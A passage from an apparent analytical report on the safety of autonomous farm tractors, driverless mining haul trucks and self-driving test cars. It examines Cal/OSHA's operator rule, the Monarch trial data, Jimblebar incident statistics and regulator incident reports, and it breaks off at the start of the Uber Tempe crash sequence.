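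The denial was easy to defend because there was no data. But Berg also told the manufacturers to reapply when they had data that "conclusively demonstrates" safety. No accident record can prove safety conclusively, and conventional tractors would not meet that standard either.

### The Monarch trial

Monarch Tractor, a California company founded in 2018, made a 40-horsepower electric tractor that could drive itself. In August 2021, Cal/OSHA granted the company a temporary experimental variance, permission to depart from a rule for an experiment. The variance covered three tractors at two vineyards for up to five years. It limited the tractors to 3.1 mph when they drove themselves and divided the trial into stages.

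| Stage | Minimum length | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 hours or one year, whichever came later | A trained operator on the tractor at all times |
| 2 | Another 500 hours, with all four seasons covered by the end | An operator on site with live video, who checked it after every obstacle alert and at least twice an hour |
| 3 | None | An operator on site monitoring live video |

Monarch could move to the next stage only if the previous one had produced no close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents. The tractor had to sound an alarm when it detected a person 16 to 33 feet ahead, slow down at 7 to 16 feet, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet. If it didn't brake, the remote operator had to stop it.

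After an emergency stop in stage 2, the remote operator had to speak to someone at the tractor before moving it again. This requirement should reduce h, the accidents the supervisor adds, by preventing mistaken restarts.

Monarch had to report any injury within 24 hours and investigate every close call it knew of. At the end of each stage, it also had to give Cal/OSHA the distance travelled, the hours worked and the number of collision-avoidance incidents. Cal/OSHA let Monarch count 500 hours from before the variance towards stage 1, and approved stage 2 in January 2022.

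Only summary figures from the trial appear to be public. Berg reports 590 hours of autonomous operation, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. In June 2022, Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, put the total at more than 1,300 operating hours without an accident, injury or close call, according to Agri-Pulse.

The rule of three estimates the upper limit on an injury rate as 3 divided by the number of hours without an injury. For 1,300 hours, that limit is about 2,300 injuries per million hours, more than 100 times the rate for ordinary farm work, so Cal/OSHA was right to call the smaller dataset too small.

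The 40,498 detections don't show how often the tractor misses people, because the count includes only those it detected. Anyone it missed would appear in the record only as an injury or a close call, if at all. The tractor also made more than one detection a minute, so it was probably detecting the same few workers repeatedly. If it had encountered 40,498 people independently and missed none, the upper limit on its chance of missing someone would be about 1 in 13,500, but the record doesn't establish either condition.

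Agri-Pulse reports that Monarch's 2021 data covered nearly 3,000 miles in more than 500 hours. That is an average of 5 or 6 mph, well above the variance's limit. The tractors may have run faster before the variance, or the mileage may have included manual driving. Either way, the figures may not describe tractors operating at the speeds Cal/OSHA approved.

When Cal/OSHA staff visited in February 2022, they found that the trial was keeping workers out of the field. Berg wrote that this defeated the trial's purpose, which was to test whether the tractor could avoid them. Winters later replied that the trial covered spraying and weeding, during which no employee would be present anyway, and that Cal/OSHA had barred workers from coming within 16 feet. The August 2021 conditions contain no such ban, although the agency may have added one later.

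The list of permitted jobs supports Winters's first point. It includes mowing, spraying, disking and hedging, which are mostly jobs that one driver does alone. Berg's examples of dangerous jobs were harvesting lettuce and broccoli and laying irrigation lines, where people walk beside the tractor. So Cal/OSHA had approved a trial of jobs that rarely put anyone in the tractor's way.

Even with workers present, the trial could not have compared supervised with unsupervised running, because every stage had a supervisor. At best, it could have compared an operator on board with one watching video. It was badly designed even for that, because one close call in stage 1 would have kept Monarch out of stage 2, so any comparison would have been with a stage that had no close calls.

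The most useful number would have been how often the remote operator had to brake because the tractor had not. If each of those errors would otherwise have caused an accident, their number per 1,000 hours is mp, the rate of accidents that supervision prevents. The variance required the operator to document such failures, but neither Monarch nor Cal/OSHA appears to have published a count. A count would in any case have underestimated the tractor's errors, because the operator checked the video every half-hour, and a tractor moving at 3.1 mph covers about 2.5 kilometres in that time.

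### The second petition

In December 2021, before the trial had finished, Monarch filed Petition 596, requesting an exception for any driver-optional tractor whose manufacturer certified that it had met the requirements of the first two stages. The tractor would also need warning signs, emergency stop buttons and the 7-foot stopping distance.

The state's experts disagreed about the rule. Berg found it clear and recommended denying the petition until the trial was complete. Kernazitskas (2022), a safety engineer on the board's staff, found in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* that the rule might be ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether someone monitoring a tractor on a laptop or phone is "stationed at the vehicular controls". Kernazitskas recommended an advisory committee. The rules could then differ for fields with no employees, with employees at least 7 feet away, and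 with employees right beside the tractor.

The board sided with Berg and rejected the petition 4 to 3 on 16 June 2022, according to the Far West Equipment Dealers Association (FWEDA), which had supported the petition. In its written decision, the board called rulemaking "premature" and told staff to follow the trial's progress. This decision made one company's trial the main source of evidence for any future change.

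By then, Vougioukas wanted the state to move faster, and told the board that some accidents would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in a wide range of real conditions, and that a trial at two sites was too restrictive to reveal them.

### What growers, manufacturers and unions argue

Growers and manufacturers first cite the driver's safety. Tim Bucher, who runs the tractor software company Agtonomy, has overturned tractors and had friends die in tractor accidents. He argues in Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* that getting the operator out of the seat already saves lives. Berg answers that removing the driver doesn't protect the people walking beside the tractor.

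Both arguments are right, but they apply to different people. A Cal/OSHA engineer counted 14 tractor deaths from 2017 to 2022, nine of them from crushing. We can't tell how many of the 14 deaths driverless tractors would have prevented without knowing how many of the victims were drivers.

Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers went further and argued that a driver on board makes accidents more likely. Miiller told the board that the driver has to communicate constantly with the operator, which has "doubled that chance for human error". Jassy Grewal of the United Food and Commercial Workers union disagreed, saying that workers in front of or behind the tractor face a very significant risk without a safety operator on it.

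Miiller thinks h in the sum is large, and Grewal thinks p is. Agri-Pulse's account of the hearing includes no measurement from either of them. By saying "doubled", Miiller also assumes that two people never catch each other's mistakes.

Jeff Jurgens of AEM, which represents equipment manufacturers, told the board that more than 500 machines had accumulated 350,000 "safe use hours" in over 40 countries. If "safe" means that nobody was hurt, the upper limit on the injury rate is about 9 per million hours, less than half the rate for ordinary farm work. That would be much better evidence than the Monarch trial provides.

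However, some of the models Jurgens counted still have drivers, and nobody has shown that the manufacturers recorded every injury. Board member Laura Stock expected heavy underreporting and would trust the data only if unions were involved. The board's executive officer, Christina Shupe, agreed with the unions that Midwestern row crops are too different from Californian farming. That difference is a good reason to doubt that people would be near a tractor equally often in both places, but a weaker reason to ignore how well the tractor detects them.

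Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, a farmworker advocacy group, fears that dust and mud could block the sensors or that branches could damage them. Winters answered that the operator can't restart a tractor with a broken sensor. But a camera partly covered by mud may keep working without signaling a fault.

Several board members also doubted that the non-union workers at Monarch's two vineyards would speak up about hazards. Winters replied that Monarch had approached unions, and that the unions could not imagine a tractor without a driver on board. The variance allowed Cal/OSHA to arrive unannounced and interview workers privately. The doubt is still serious, because a close call is often recorded only if the person who was nearly hit reports it.

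Berg raised a different risk, that robots would set a faster pace for workers, causing heat illness and strain injuries. Larry Jacobs, an organic vegetable grower, told the board that his staff love the machines and find their jobs easier. Jacobs employs them, so it would be better to hear from the workers directly. Hernan Hernandez of the California Farmworker Foundation, a former farmworker, said workers care about safety but also want the chance to earn more.

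### The empty field

In an August 2024 memo to the board, Cal/OSHA's new chief, Debra Lee, dropped the agency's opposition to autonomous farm vehicles but recommended starting with machines that weigh less than 500 pounds, have less than 20 horsepower and move no faster than 2 mph, Agri-Pulse reports. Lee also dismissed the Monarch trial because no workers had been in the fields.

The proposed limits would make accidents less harmful but not necessarily less likely. They would also exclude most of the machines in dispute. Monarch's tractor has twice the permitted power, and Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* puts the speed of commercial models at 8 to 12 mph.

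A memo that August also clarified that farmers may use driverless tractors when no people are present. According to Western Livestock Journal, this is because a field without employees is not a worksite under Cal/OSHA's jurisdiction, so the rule doesn't apply and farmers don't need a variance. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau welcomed the clarification but pointed out in the journal's article *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* that many farm jobs need people around.

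The meaning of "empty" is less clear. According to Agri-Pulse, the memo requires that no workers be in the "zone of danger", which could allow an employee to watch from the edge of the field. But if the whole field must be free of employees, a supervisor on foot there could trigger the operator rule, while a tractor that nobody watches would be legal.

This matters for six robots that treat vines with ultraviolet light at night near Hopland, in Mendocino County. Each weighs about 900 pounds, and a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner considers this kind of night work consistent with the empty-field reading, but The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported in August that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed it.

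An empty field protects employees without relying on sensors or a supervisor's attention, as long as it stays empty. But the jurisdictional argument leaves out people who aren't employees, such as a farmer's child or a trespasser.

### The committee and the impasse

In November 2024, the board told its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data. Manufacturers, growers, unions, farmworker groups, regulators and engineers took part. The committee met three times in 2025, the last time in August in Salinas, where it saw a field demonstration.

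It found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors in California or abroad. The staff then gave the board four options:

1. Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's rules for self-driving cars.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before sale or use, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses.
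4. Make no new rule and rely on variances.

The third option would do the most to fill the gap in the data because it would add records of near misses from working farms. Growers objected that Cal/OSHA could not handle hundreds of applications, and several of their allies preferred the fourth option. But the fourth depends on a process that only Monarch had completed by then, though Agtonomy had applied for a variance in January 2025.

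AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) reports that on 20 November 2025 the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and asked for a faster solution. "Declined" may be too strong, because the board's *November 2025 Agenda* (2025) lists the committee's work as an update, and the chair, Joseph Alioto, described the staff report as purely informational.

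One day before that meeting, Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers in Livermore, effective immediately. The company had laid off its workforce before the trial was finished, and the variance was due to expire in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it. Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that the collapse changed nothing because the process had already stalled. Unions wanted data from Californian farms, but Miiller said "that data cannot be collected under existing law".

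Miiller is largely right about driverless tractors working near employees, since only a variance would allow them. But companies can collect useful data with an operator on board, which the rule permits. They could run self-driving tractors through thousands of hours of harvest work and count every time the operator had to stop one for a worker it had failed to detect.

That would measure how well the tractors detect people, which is much of what the board wants to know. It would also partly address the concern of David Harrison, a labour representative on the board, who worried about putting employees at risk "for the sake of collecting data". It would not show how well a remote supervisor performs, and the operator on board could still die in a rollover. Few farmers would pay for it, since it saves no labour.

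The Mendocino Voice found nothing on autonomous equipment in the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's agendas from January to August 2026. The latest step since the board's 17 September meeting is an all-day online stakeholder meeting on 1 December 2026, listed in its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings*. The notice describes this as a first meeting and lists the sections of the code under consideration as "TBD", so the board appears to be starting a new round of consultation. Any proposed amendment would then need a 45-day public comment period, so a change before 2027 is very unlikely.

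## A Western Australian mine that replaced its truck drivers

Mining companies already run driverless machines near employees, which Californian growers are still asking to do. In the mid-2010s, BHP replaced the haul truck drivers at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine it operates in Western Australia, with driverless trucks. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), published in the World Safety Organization's *World Safety Journal*, compares incidents involving driven and driverless trucks during the change. It does not name the mine, but *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review funded by NIOSH, identifies it as Jimblebar.

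The mine's accident record covers trucks with drivers and driverless trucks supervised from a control room, but no unsupervised trucks. It therefore shows how accidents changed when drivers left the cab, but not whether the controllers prevented more accidents than they caused.

### Permission to use a stretch of road

A central computer keeps driverless haul trucks apart by letting only one of them use each section of road at a time, a technique that comes from the railways. Hamada and Saito, in *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization*, describe the version made by the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi. Ishimoto and Hamada (2020), in *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining*, explain how its parts fit together. A trip goes roughly like this:

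1. Someone in the office, or the fleet software following a preset plan, gives the truck a destination, such as an excavator.
2. The traffic computer divides the route into sections and reserves one for the truck.
3. The truck follows a stored map, using satellite positioning and motion sensors. It slows or stops if its own sensors detect an obstacle.
4. Near the end of its section, the truck requests the next one. If another truck has that section, the computer refuses and the truck stops before the boundary.

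Water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles still have drivers and don't follow fixed routes, so the computer can't reserve road for them as it does for the driverless trucks. Instead, it tracks a buffer area in front of each one. When the buffer overlaps a section reserved for a driverless truck, a screen in the cab warns the driver, and the computer signals the truck to slow down or stop. The reservations should keep two driverless trucks from ever using the same piece of road at the same time, but keeping a driverless truck away from a water cart depends on the cart driver's attention, the radio link and the truck's brakes.

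Ishimoto and Hamada divide the protection into four layers. The mine provides the first two, which are rules and training, then barriers and signs. The manufacturer provides the third, ordinary control functions such as permissions and obstacle detection, and the fourth, simple safety functions including a remote stop for people on the ground. Ishimoto and Hamada warn that the manufacturer's layers can't ensure safety unless the mine's layers work too. A farmer who buys a driverless tractor has to provide the same rules, training and barriers, usually without a safety department.

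At Jimblebar, controllers tipped loads remotely when a truck couldn't complete its assignment, cleared trucks to pass detected objects, and gave trucks new assignments. Someone also had to create slow zones when roads were wet, because the trucks couldn't detect this. Controllers can't see it from an office either, so they rely on people in the pit to report it.

In Pascoe's earlier research, one controller described looking after an average of 25 trucks and doing the thinking that 40 drivers had previously done for themselves. The controller called the work "relentless". Someone who did nothing but watch 25 trucks in turn could give each one 2.4 minutes an hour. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also cite observations of controllers working up to six hours without a break. A controller in this position, like the supervisor of a large robot fleet on a farm, will rarely catch an error that the machine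 doesn't report.

People in the pit have new duties as well. A light-vehicle driver who wants to inspect a work area has to lock the area electronically to keep the trucks out. A vehicle without the tracking equipment needs an escort that has it. Bulldozer drivers clearing up around an excavator have to watch their screens, because the trucks' lanes can switch from one side of the excavator to the other.

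### 998 incidents

Pascoe and colleagues searched the mine's database for financial years 2014 to 2018, read the descriptions of 1,223 incidents, and identified 998 that involved a haul truck. They classified each by type, by the hazard behind it, and by whether the truck had a driver.

The article gives incident rates but not the hours behind them, which can be calculated by dividing incidents by rate. For the trucks with drivers, 566 ÷ 968 gives 0.585 million hours, and for the driverless trucks, 432 ÷ 866 gives 0.499 million. The total of 1.08 million agrees with the article's statement that the trucks drove more than a million hours.

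| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours, as published | 968 | 866 |
| Hours driven, calculated | 585,000 | 499,000 |
| Driver or technician injuries | 136 | 3 |
| Those injuries per million hours, calculated | 233 | 6 |

Driverless trucks had an 11% lower incident rate, but chance could explain the difference. If incidents occur independently, the 95% range runs from 21% lower to 1% higher. The real range is wider because one wet night can make several trucks slide.

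The difference in injuries is far too large to be chance. Even with the uncertainty in a count of three, the driverless rate is unlikely to exceed about 18 per million hours, less than a tenth of the drivers' rate. Most of the improvement therefore came from a reduction in b, the injuries to the person on board, rather than from fewer incidents.

Back, shoulder and neck injuries were the largest group of incidents in the driven trucks. Drivers sat for long periods, travelled over rough roads, and were jolted when an excavator dropped rock into the tray behind them. Removing the driver prevents these injuries. Technicians still got hurt. One strained a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, one was injured when a truck's retarder (a device that slows it) engaged suddenly during a test, and one touched a spinning laser sensor that looked stationary.

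These two counts leave out some injuries. In August 2014, a driverless truck at Jimblebar collided with a water cart and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries, but none of the three technician injuries matches that case. Pascoe and colleagues gave each incident only one type, so they presumably classified this one as truck damage. Counting the injury would raise the driverless rate from 6 to 8 per million hours. Collisions involving driven trucks may have caused similar uncounted injuries, so the comparison is sound for people who work in or on the trucks but less complete for people nearby.

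A tractor driver would probably gain less from leaving the cab, because the mine's largest source of injuries, boulders dropped into trucks, is mostly absent on a farm. Falls from steps and ladders, however, are a leading cause of farm injuries. Pascoe and colleagues attributed only one incident at the mine to climbing on or off a driven truck, possibly because the mine used boarding ramps to change drivers.

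### How the incidents changed

The next table groups similar incident types and gives a calculated rate per million hours for each. The groups don't match exactly because Pascoe and colleagues used different categories for the two kinds of truck.

| Incident | With drivers: count | With drivers: rate | Driverless: count | Driverless: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between the truck and another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
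| Breach of a procedure | 102 | 174 | 32 | 64 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact with the crusher | 24 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| Truck slid or left its lane | 20 | 34 | 190 | 381 |
| System detected a possible collision | No such category | – | 135 | 271 |

Permission control worked well where it applied. Drivers had failed to give way to another truck 74 times, because they were unsure who had priority, hadn't noticed oncoming traffic, or forgot. Between driverless trucks, this never happened. Fixed lanes also kept the trucks from backing into the crusher, where drivers had misjudged the width of the bay or lost sight of it in dust. (The one driverless crusher incident was a rock falling from a tray.)

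The hourly rate of contact with other machines fell by 71%. This is probably the most useful comparison in the study, because a collision leaves damage whether or not anyone is driving. Many of the contacts involving driven trucks happened when an excavator hit the tray during loading. Some of the fall may come from reduced reporting, since a driverless truck has nobody aboard to feel the blow and complain.

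Lane breaches made up 44% of the driverless incidents. Some happened when the radio network dropped out and trucks stopped abruptly. Others happened at the edge of a slow zone, where early versions of the system braked at once from 60 to 20 km/h. Trucks also slid after braking for an object that suddenly appeared on their sensors, and they could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider. Wet roads made all of this worse. A driver would notice the rain, slow down and warn the others by radio.

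Lapses of attention became less common but did not disappear. Pascoe and colleagues attributed 140 incidents, or 239 per million hours, to truck drivers who were unaware of something. In the driverless operation, they attributed 20 incidents, or 40 per million hours, to people in other machines who were unaware of a truck.

People could also override a truck that had detected a real obstacle. A truck reversing to tip its load would stop when it detected a *windrow* (a bank of earth that marks an edge). If nobody had surveyed the windrow into the computer's map, the technician's screen could show no obstacle. Once the technician overrode the stop, the truck carried on towards the tipping point and over the bank. This is the same mistake as a farmer's careless tap on "continue", and it adds to h.

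### How far to trust the comparison

The 11% difference depends heavily on what counts as an incident. As with tractors, driverless trucks can log events that a driver wouldn't report. The mine recorded a driven truck leaving its lane mainly when it slid (20 times) or hit a road divider (54 times). It had no category for drivers equivalent to the 135 possible collisions that the driverless system detected. Without the lane breaches and possible collisions, the driverless trucks had 107 incidents, or 215 per million hours, 78% below the drivers' rate.

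That figure is too favorable, because some lane breaches were dangerous. In March 2019, after the study period, an unloaded driverless truck at Jimblebar lost traction in bad weather, slid into the path of a loaded one and collided with it, according to the trade publication AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Nobody was in either truck, but a water cart with a driver could have been in the other lane.

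The mine's filing system, by contrast, tended to lower the count. Pascoe knew of several driverless incidents that a search of the safety records didn't find, because the mine had filed a significant share of such incidents as "financial", an understandable choice when a truck was damaged with nobody in it. Anyone who searches only the safety category will therefore undercount driverless incidents and make the trucks look safer than they are. Pascoe and colleagues included the financial category, which should have corrected most of the undercount in their own figures.

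Timing is harder to correct for. The driven trucks did much of their work early in the period, while the driverless ones did more of theirs later. If the mine was becoming safer anyway, the comparison favours the driverless trucks. But those trucks were new and engineers were still fixing their faults, so a mature fleet might do better. Comparing trucks at a single mine removes many of the differences in roads, ore and management that distort comparisons between mines. However, the study relied on one company's incident descriptions, which Pascoe and colleagues acknowledge other researchers might classify differently.

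The article's first figure has a more basic problem. It gives the rate for all haul trucks at the site in each financial year:

| Financial year | Incidents per million hours |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589 |
| 2015 | 858 |
| 2016 | 724 |
| 2017 | 540 |
| 2018 | 51 |

The text gives a site average of 921, but all five yearly figures are lower, so 921 can't be their average. Even at the 2015 rate, the trucks would have had about 930 incidents in 1.08 million hours, not 998. The yearly figures therefore can't describe the same incidents and hours as the rest of the article. The average of 921 agrees with the published rates for the two kinds of truck, so the error is probably in the yearly figures, perhaps because they use a different count of hours.

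This matters because the yearly figures are the source of a widely repeated claim. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that Jimblebar's incident rate fell by more than 90%, from 590 to 51. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for the Australian coal industry, cites the same fall as an example of how much lower the collision risk is with driverless trucks.

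The fall is in the whole site's rate, which combines driven and driverless trucks and counts incidents of every kind, including sore backs. At the average rates for the two kinds of truck, replacing every driver would have cut the site's rate from 968 to 866, so something else must explain the rest of the fall. Nearly all of the fall came in a single year, when the rate dropped from 540 to 51 after declining by only 8% from 2014 to 2017. A change in how the mine recorded incidents or hours could produce such a drop more easily than a change in the trucks.

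The mining companies' own comparisons between sites are more relevant to collisions. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, BHP said in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks. That is close to the 71% fall in machine contacts calculated above, although the years and the comparison group differ. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its sites with drivers. Most of its driverless sites are in Australia, so differences between countries could account for part of the gap.

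Jimblebar's trucks detected 271 possible collisions per million hours, about a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate of near misses at driverless sites. Jimblebar's owner and Rio Tinto are almost certainly counting different things, so we can't compare their rates with each other, though we can compare driverless with driven trucks within each company.

### What the regulator's summaries add

Pascoe and colleagues mostly report totals, which reveal little about how collisions happen. Western Australia's mine safety regulator publishes short accounts of incidents that mines report to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 accounts involving driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. These accounts show where people came into danger, but they can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because the operating hours aren't available and mines report only the more serious incidents.

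In 18 of the 53 incidents, a vehicle with a driver entered the path of a driverless truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In another 10, a truck lost traction on a wet road, and two of those trucks hit another driverless truck. Ten incidents came from various mechanical or electrical failures, and three happened while a person was driving the truck. Lightning struck one unoccupied truck, exploding a tyre and damaging the cab, and the incident would have been much worse with a driver inside.

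Several of the 18 crossings involved the screen that should prevent them:

- A water cart driver saw the truck on the screen in March 2016 and judged that there was room. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two collided.
- Another water cart driver, dazzled by a light tower at night in June 2019, used the screen to locate the trucks and misread it. The cart stopped three metres from the truck.
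- A light vehicle driver was zooming out on the screen in January 2015 when the truck's headlights turned towards the vehicle. They stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.
- Another driver was looking down at a screen mounted between the front seats in December 2014. That time the gap was about four metres.

A screen gives drivers information they wouldn't otherwise have, but they have to look away from the road to read it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that the screen's design deserves more attention. A louder warning or a better-placed screen might have helped in some of these cases. Most people near a farm robot have no screen, and a child or a delivery driver won't have been trained either.

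One near miss in January 2018 probably had a different cause. The driver of a light vehicle went through a junction without stopping, less than 10 metres from a turning haul truck, and didn't report it. The incident was discovered only through the truck's records. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to brake, which it did. They point out that the same behaviour on a wet road could kill someone.

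The traction cases show a weakness in responding to every problem by braking. In July 2017, an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It braked to 9 km/h, left its path, braked harder in response, and slid into a windrow. Investigators found that someone had put too much water on the ramp and that the truck had worked as designed. A good driver might have slowed before the ramp or braked more gently. A tractor at 8 km/h has much less momentum, but it may be on a slope with no windrow at the bottom.

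A person at the controls doesn't always notice what is near a haul truck, though. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a loaded truck with a driver that hit a light vehicle and pushed it about 40 metres down a wet ramp. The truck stopped only when the people in the light vehicle reached its driver by radio. (WorkSafe WA is Western Australia's regulator and has no connection with New Zealand's WorkSafe.)

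### The water cart collision

A planning error made in an office led to a collision in the pit at Jimblebar in August 2014. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller on the night shift directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and make a loop so that it could back under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had signposted them on the ground or told the drivers about them.

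A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen that could show the truck's path but was not fully aware of where the truck was about to go. The truck turned across the cart's path at about 40 km/h. The driver tried to get out of the way and the truck detected the cart, but too late to prevent the collision.

Who made the dangerous error depends partly on how error is defined. The truck followed a valid route from the controller, and the cart driver was travelling on what looked like an ordinary road. WorkSafe WA attributes the accident to inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. In the simple sum, one analyst might count the accident in m because the machine drove into the cart, and another might count it in h because people released the loop without marking it.

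A human truck driver might well have prevented the accident, since the driver would have seen the cart's lights and could have waited before turning. But this is far from certain, because drivers at the same mine failed to give way to another truck 74 times. The controller, who was the person in the loop, had no view of the junction from the cab.

Pascoe and colleagues report that mines in Western Australia later changed the system so that driverless trucks could predict when another vehicle was heading for their route and slow down before it got there. This helps only with vehicles that transmit their position. The trucks have to detect anything else with their own laser and radar sensors.

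An equivalent mistake on a farm would be to draw a new turning area on the tractor's map and forget to tell the grain truck's driver. A field has fewer vehicles than a pit, and a tractor is much slower than a haul truck. But the grain truck's driver probably has no warning screen, and few farms have a formal procedure for changing a map.

### Two trucks that moved as workers boarded them

Stopping is the normal response of a driverless truck to a lost connection, and it is usually a safe one. The danger can come when the connection returns. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* gives the sequence for a near miss in December 2019:

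1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two driverless trucks stopped.
2. The mine sent two operators to drive the trucks away by hand.
3. Staff believed that none of the trucks in the area could resume by themselves. They gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles nearby that had lost their connection.
4. The two trucks had in fact kept their connection. They had stopped because the system puts a safety bubble around any vehicle that has lost contact, and a bubble was blocking their way.
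5. While the operators were moving to board, someone deactivated the last of those vehicles. Its bubble disappeared.
6. The trucks returned to their previous command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.

One operator got into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past. Neither was hurt.

The trucks were in "exception" mode, so they would resume as soon as the problem cleared. They should have been in "suspended" mode before anyone approached. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators didn't notice them. The trucks' sensors also failed to detect a person about to board. WorkSafe WA suggests earlier communication faults may have made the operators less alert to the danger.

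Haight and Burgess-Limerick use this case to argue that serious accidents can happen when every component works as its designers intended. The software here did work as intended, but the design was poor. A truck that resumes by itself should either detect anyone standing next to it or wait for a person to confirm that nobody is there.

Other mines have had collisions after a connection returned. In February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when communications failed. When they came back, the truck stayed still at first because its sensors detected a parked truck behind it, but then it reversed into that truck. Mining Monthly reports that an excavator operator at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland left the cab during a communications failure. The connection returned while the operator was getting back in, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator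 before the operator could move the boom, but nobody was hurt.

This lesson applies almost unchanged to farms. A tractor that pauses for a deer and moves off when the deer leaves, like the one at Harper Adams, is in the equivalent of exception mode while it waits. If the farmer walks up to unclog the planter during the pause, the tractor may start again once the deer has gone, unless its sensors detect the farmer. A cheap remedy is a switch on the outside of the machine that keeps it stopped until the person who used the switch releases it.

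### Mixing driven and driverless machines

Keeping people out altogether would prevent most of these dangers. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's mining code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), which Australia's grain industry took as a model, recommends this where possible. Ishimoto and Hamada think complete separation is hard at a working mine, because graders, water carts and repair crews need the same roads, and people still have to start, move and maintain the trucks.

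Separating driverless trucks from vehicles with drivers would reduce the number of incidents in which somebody could get hurt. In 18 of the 53 summaries, a driver was in the truck's path. A collision between two driverless trucks would lose the company money but would not put a driver at risk. Separation would not necessarily reduce the total number of incidents, since most lane breaches did not depend on another vehicle.

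Most mines that introduced driverless trucks kept them apart from driven trucks, but more recent ones run both together, Haight and Burgess-Limerick report. One mine with 82 trucks to convert mixed the two kinds during the change because its roads were too complicated for separate fleets. Its system treats the driven trucks as if they were driverless, which should bring some of the benefit of permission control if the drivers obey it. At a new Australian coal mine, driverless trucks carry waste rock and driven trucks carry coal, and both use the main roads. The mine's managers found the hardest part was training everyone on site to work safely around the driverless trucks.

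A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales shows how little a remote supervisor may help when machines are not kept apart. In May 2019, a trainee under instruction was supervising three bulldozers that pushed earth back and forth by themselves. A rule barred other machines from each bulldozer's working strip, but no collision avoidance system was in operation. An excavator operator clearing loose rock moved past the end of a windrow and into one of the strips.

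The bulldozer in that strip was reversing. The supervisor had just switched the screen to another bulldozer to find out why it had stopped. The screen showed the selected machine in four large pictures and the others only in small ones at the side. The reversing bulldozer hit the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways and kept driving toward its programmed position. It stopped 14 seconds after the first contact, when its control system registered a fault. The excavator operator was unhurt.

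The supervisor had only three machines to watch and could see the collision on the screen, but didn't press stop in those 14 seconds, so p was zero on this occasion. One case can't give a catch rate, because investigation reports rarely include supervisors who prevent a collision. But it fits the earlier estimate that someone dealing with one robot's request is unlikely to catch another robot's unreported error.

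### Newer figures

The 53 summaries end in 2021, and some later official publications do not separate driverless trucks from driven ones. One is WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, which accompanied the regulator's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025). It says that reports of collisions, rollovers and uncontrolled movements at mines are too frequent, but it covers light vehicles, heavy haulage and other mobile machines together. The examples it highlights include a road train that rolled over and a light vehicle that drove into the back of another.

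The number of driverless trucks has since grown quickly. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a count of 1,070 worldwide in 2022 and a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. HVIA, an Australian heavy vehicle association, reports that the data company GlobalData was tracking 3,832 by July 2025. The following month, GlobalData counted 2,090 in China alone. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that a fleet of 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine in Western Australia has moved more than 500 million tonnes.

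If each of the 3,832 trucks works 6,000 hours a year (an assumption), together they drive about 23 million hours a year, more than 20 times as many as both of Jimblebar's fleets drove during the study. They would take about 15 months to reach the 29 million hours that driverless tractors would have to run without a death to match ordinary farm work. Mining therefore has enough driverless hours to measure how often the machines kill people, which farming will lack for years. To make that measurement possible, regulators and companies would have to publish deaths and hours for driverless trucks separately, and include the people in the water carts and light vehicles around them.

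## Safety drivers and monitors inside self-driving cars

California's tractor rule keeps a person at the controls of a machine that steers itself. Companies testing self-driving cars pay people to do much the same job on public roads. Their crash records show fairly directly what happens when these people miss an error, but show much less about how often they catch one.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. The car, a modified Volvo, had a safety driver at the wheel and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and a video of the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle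 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
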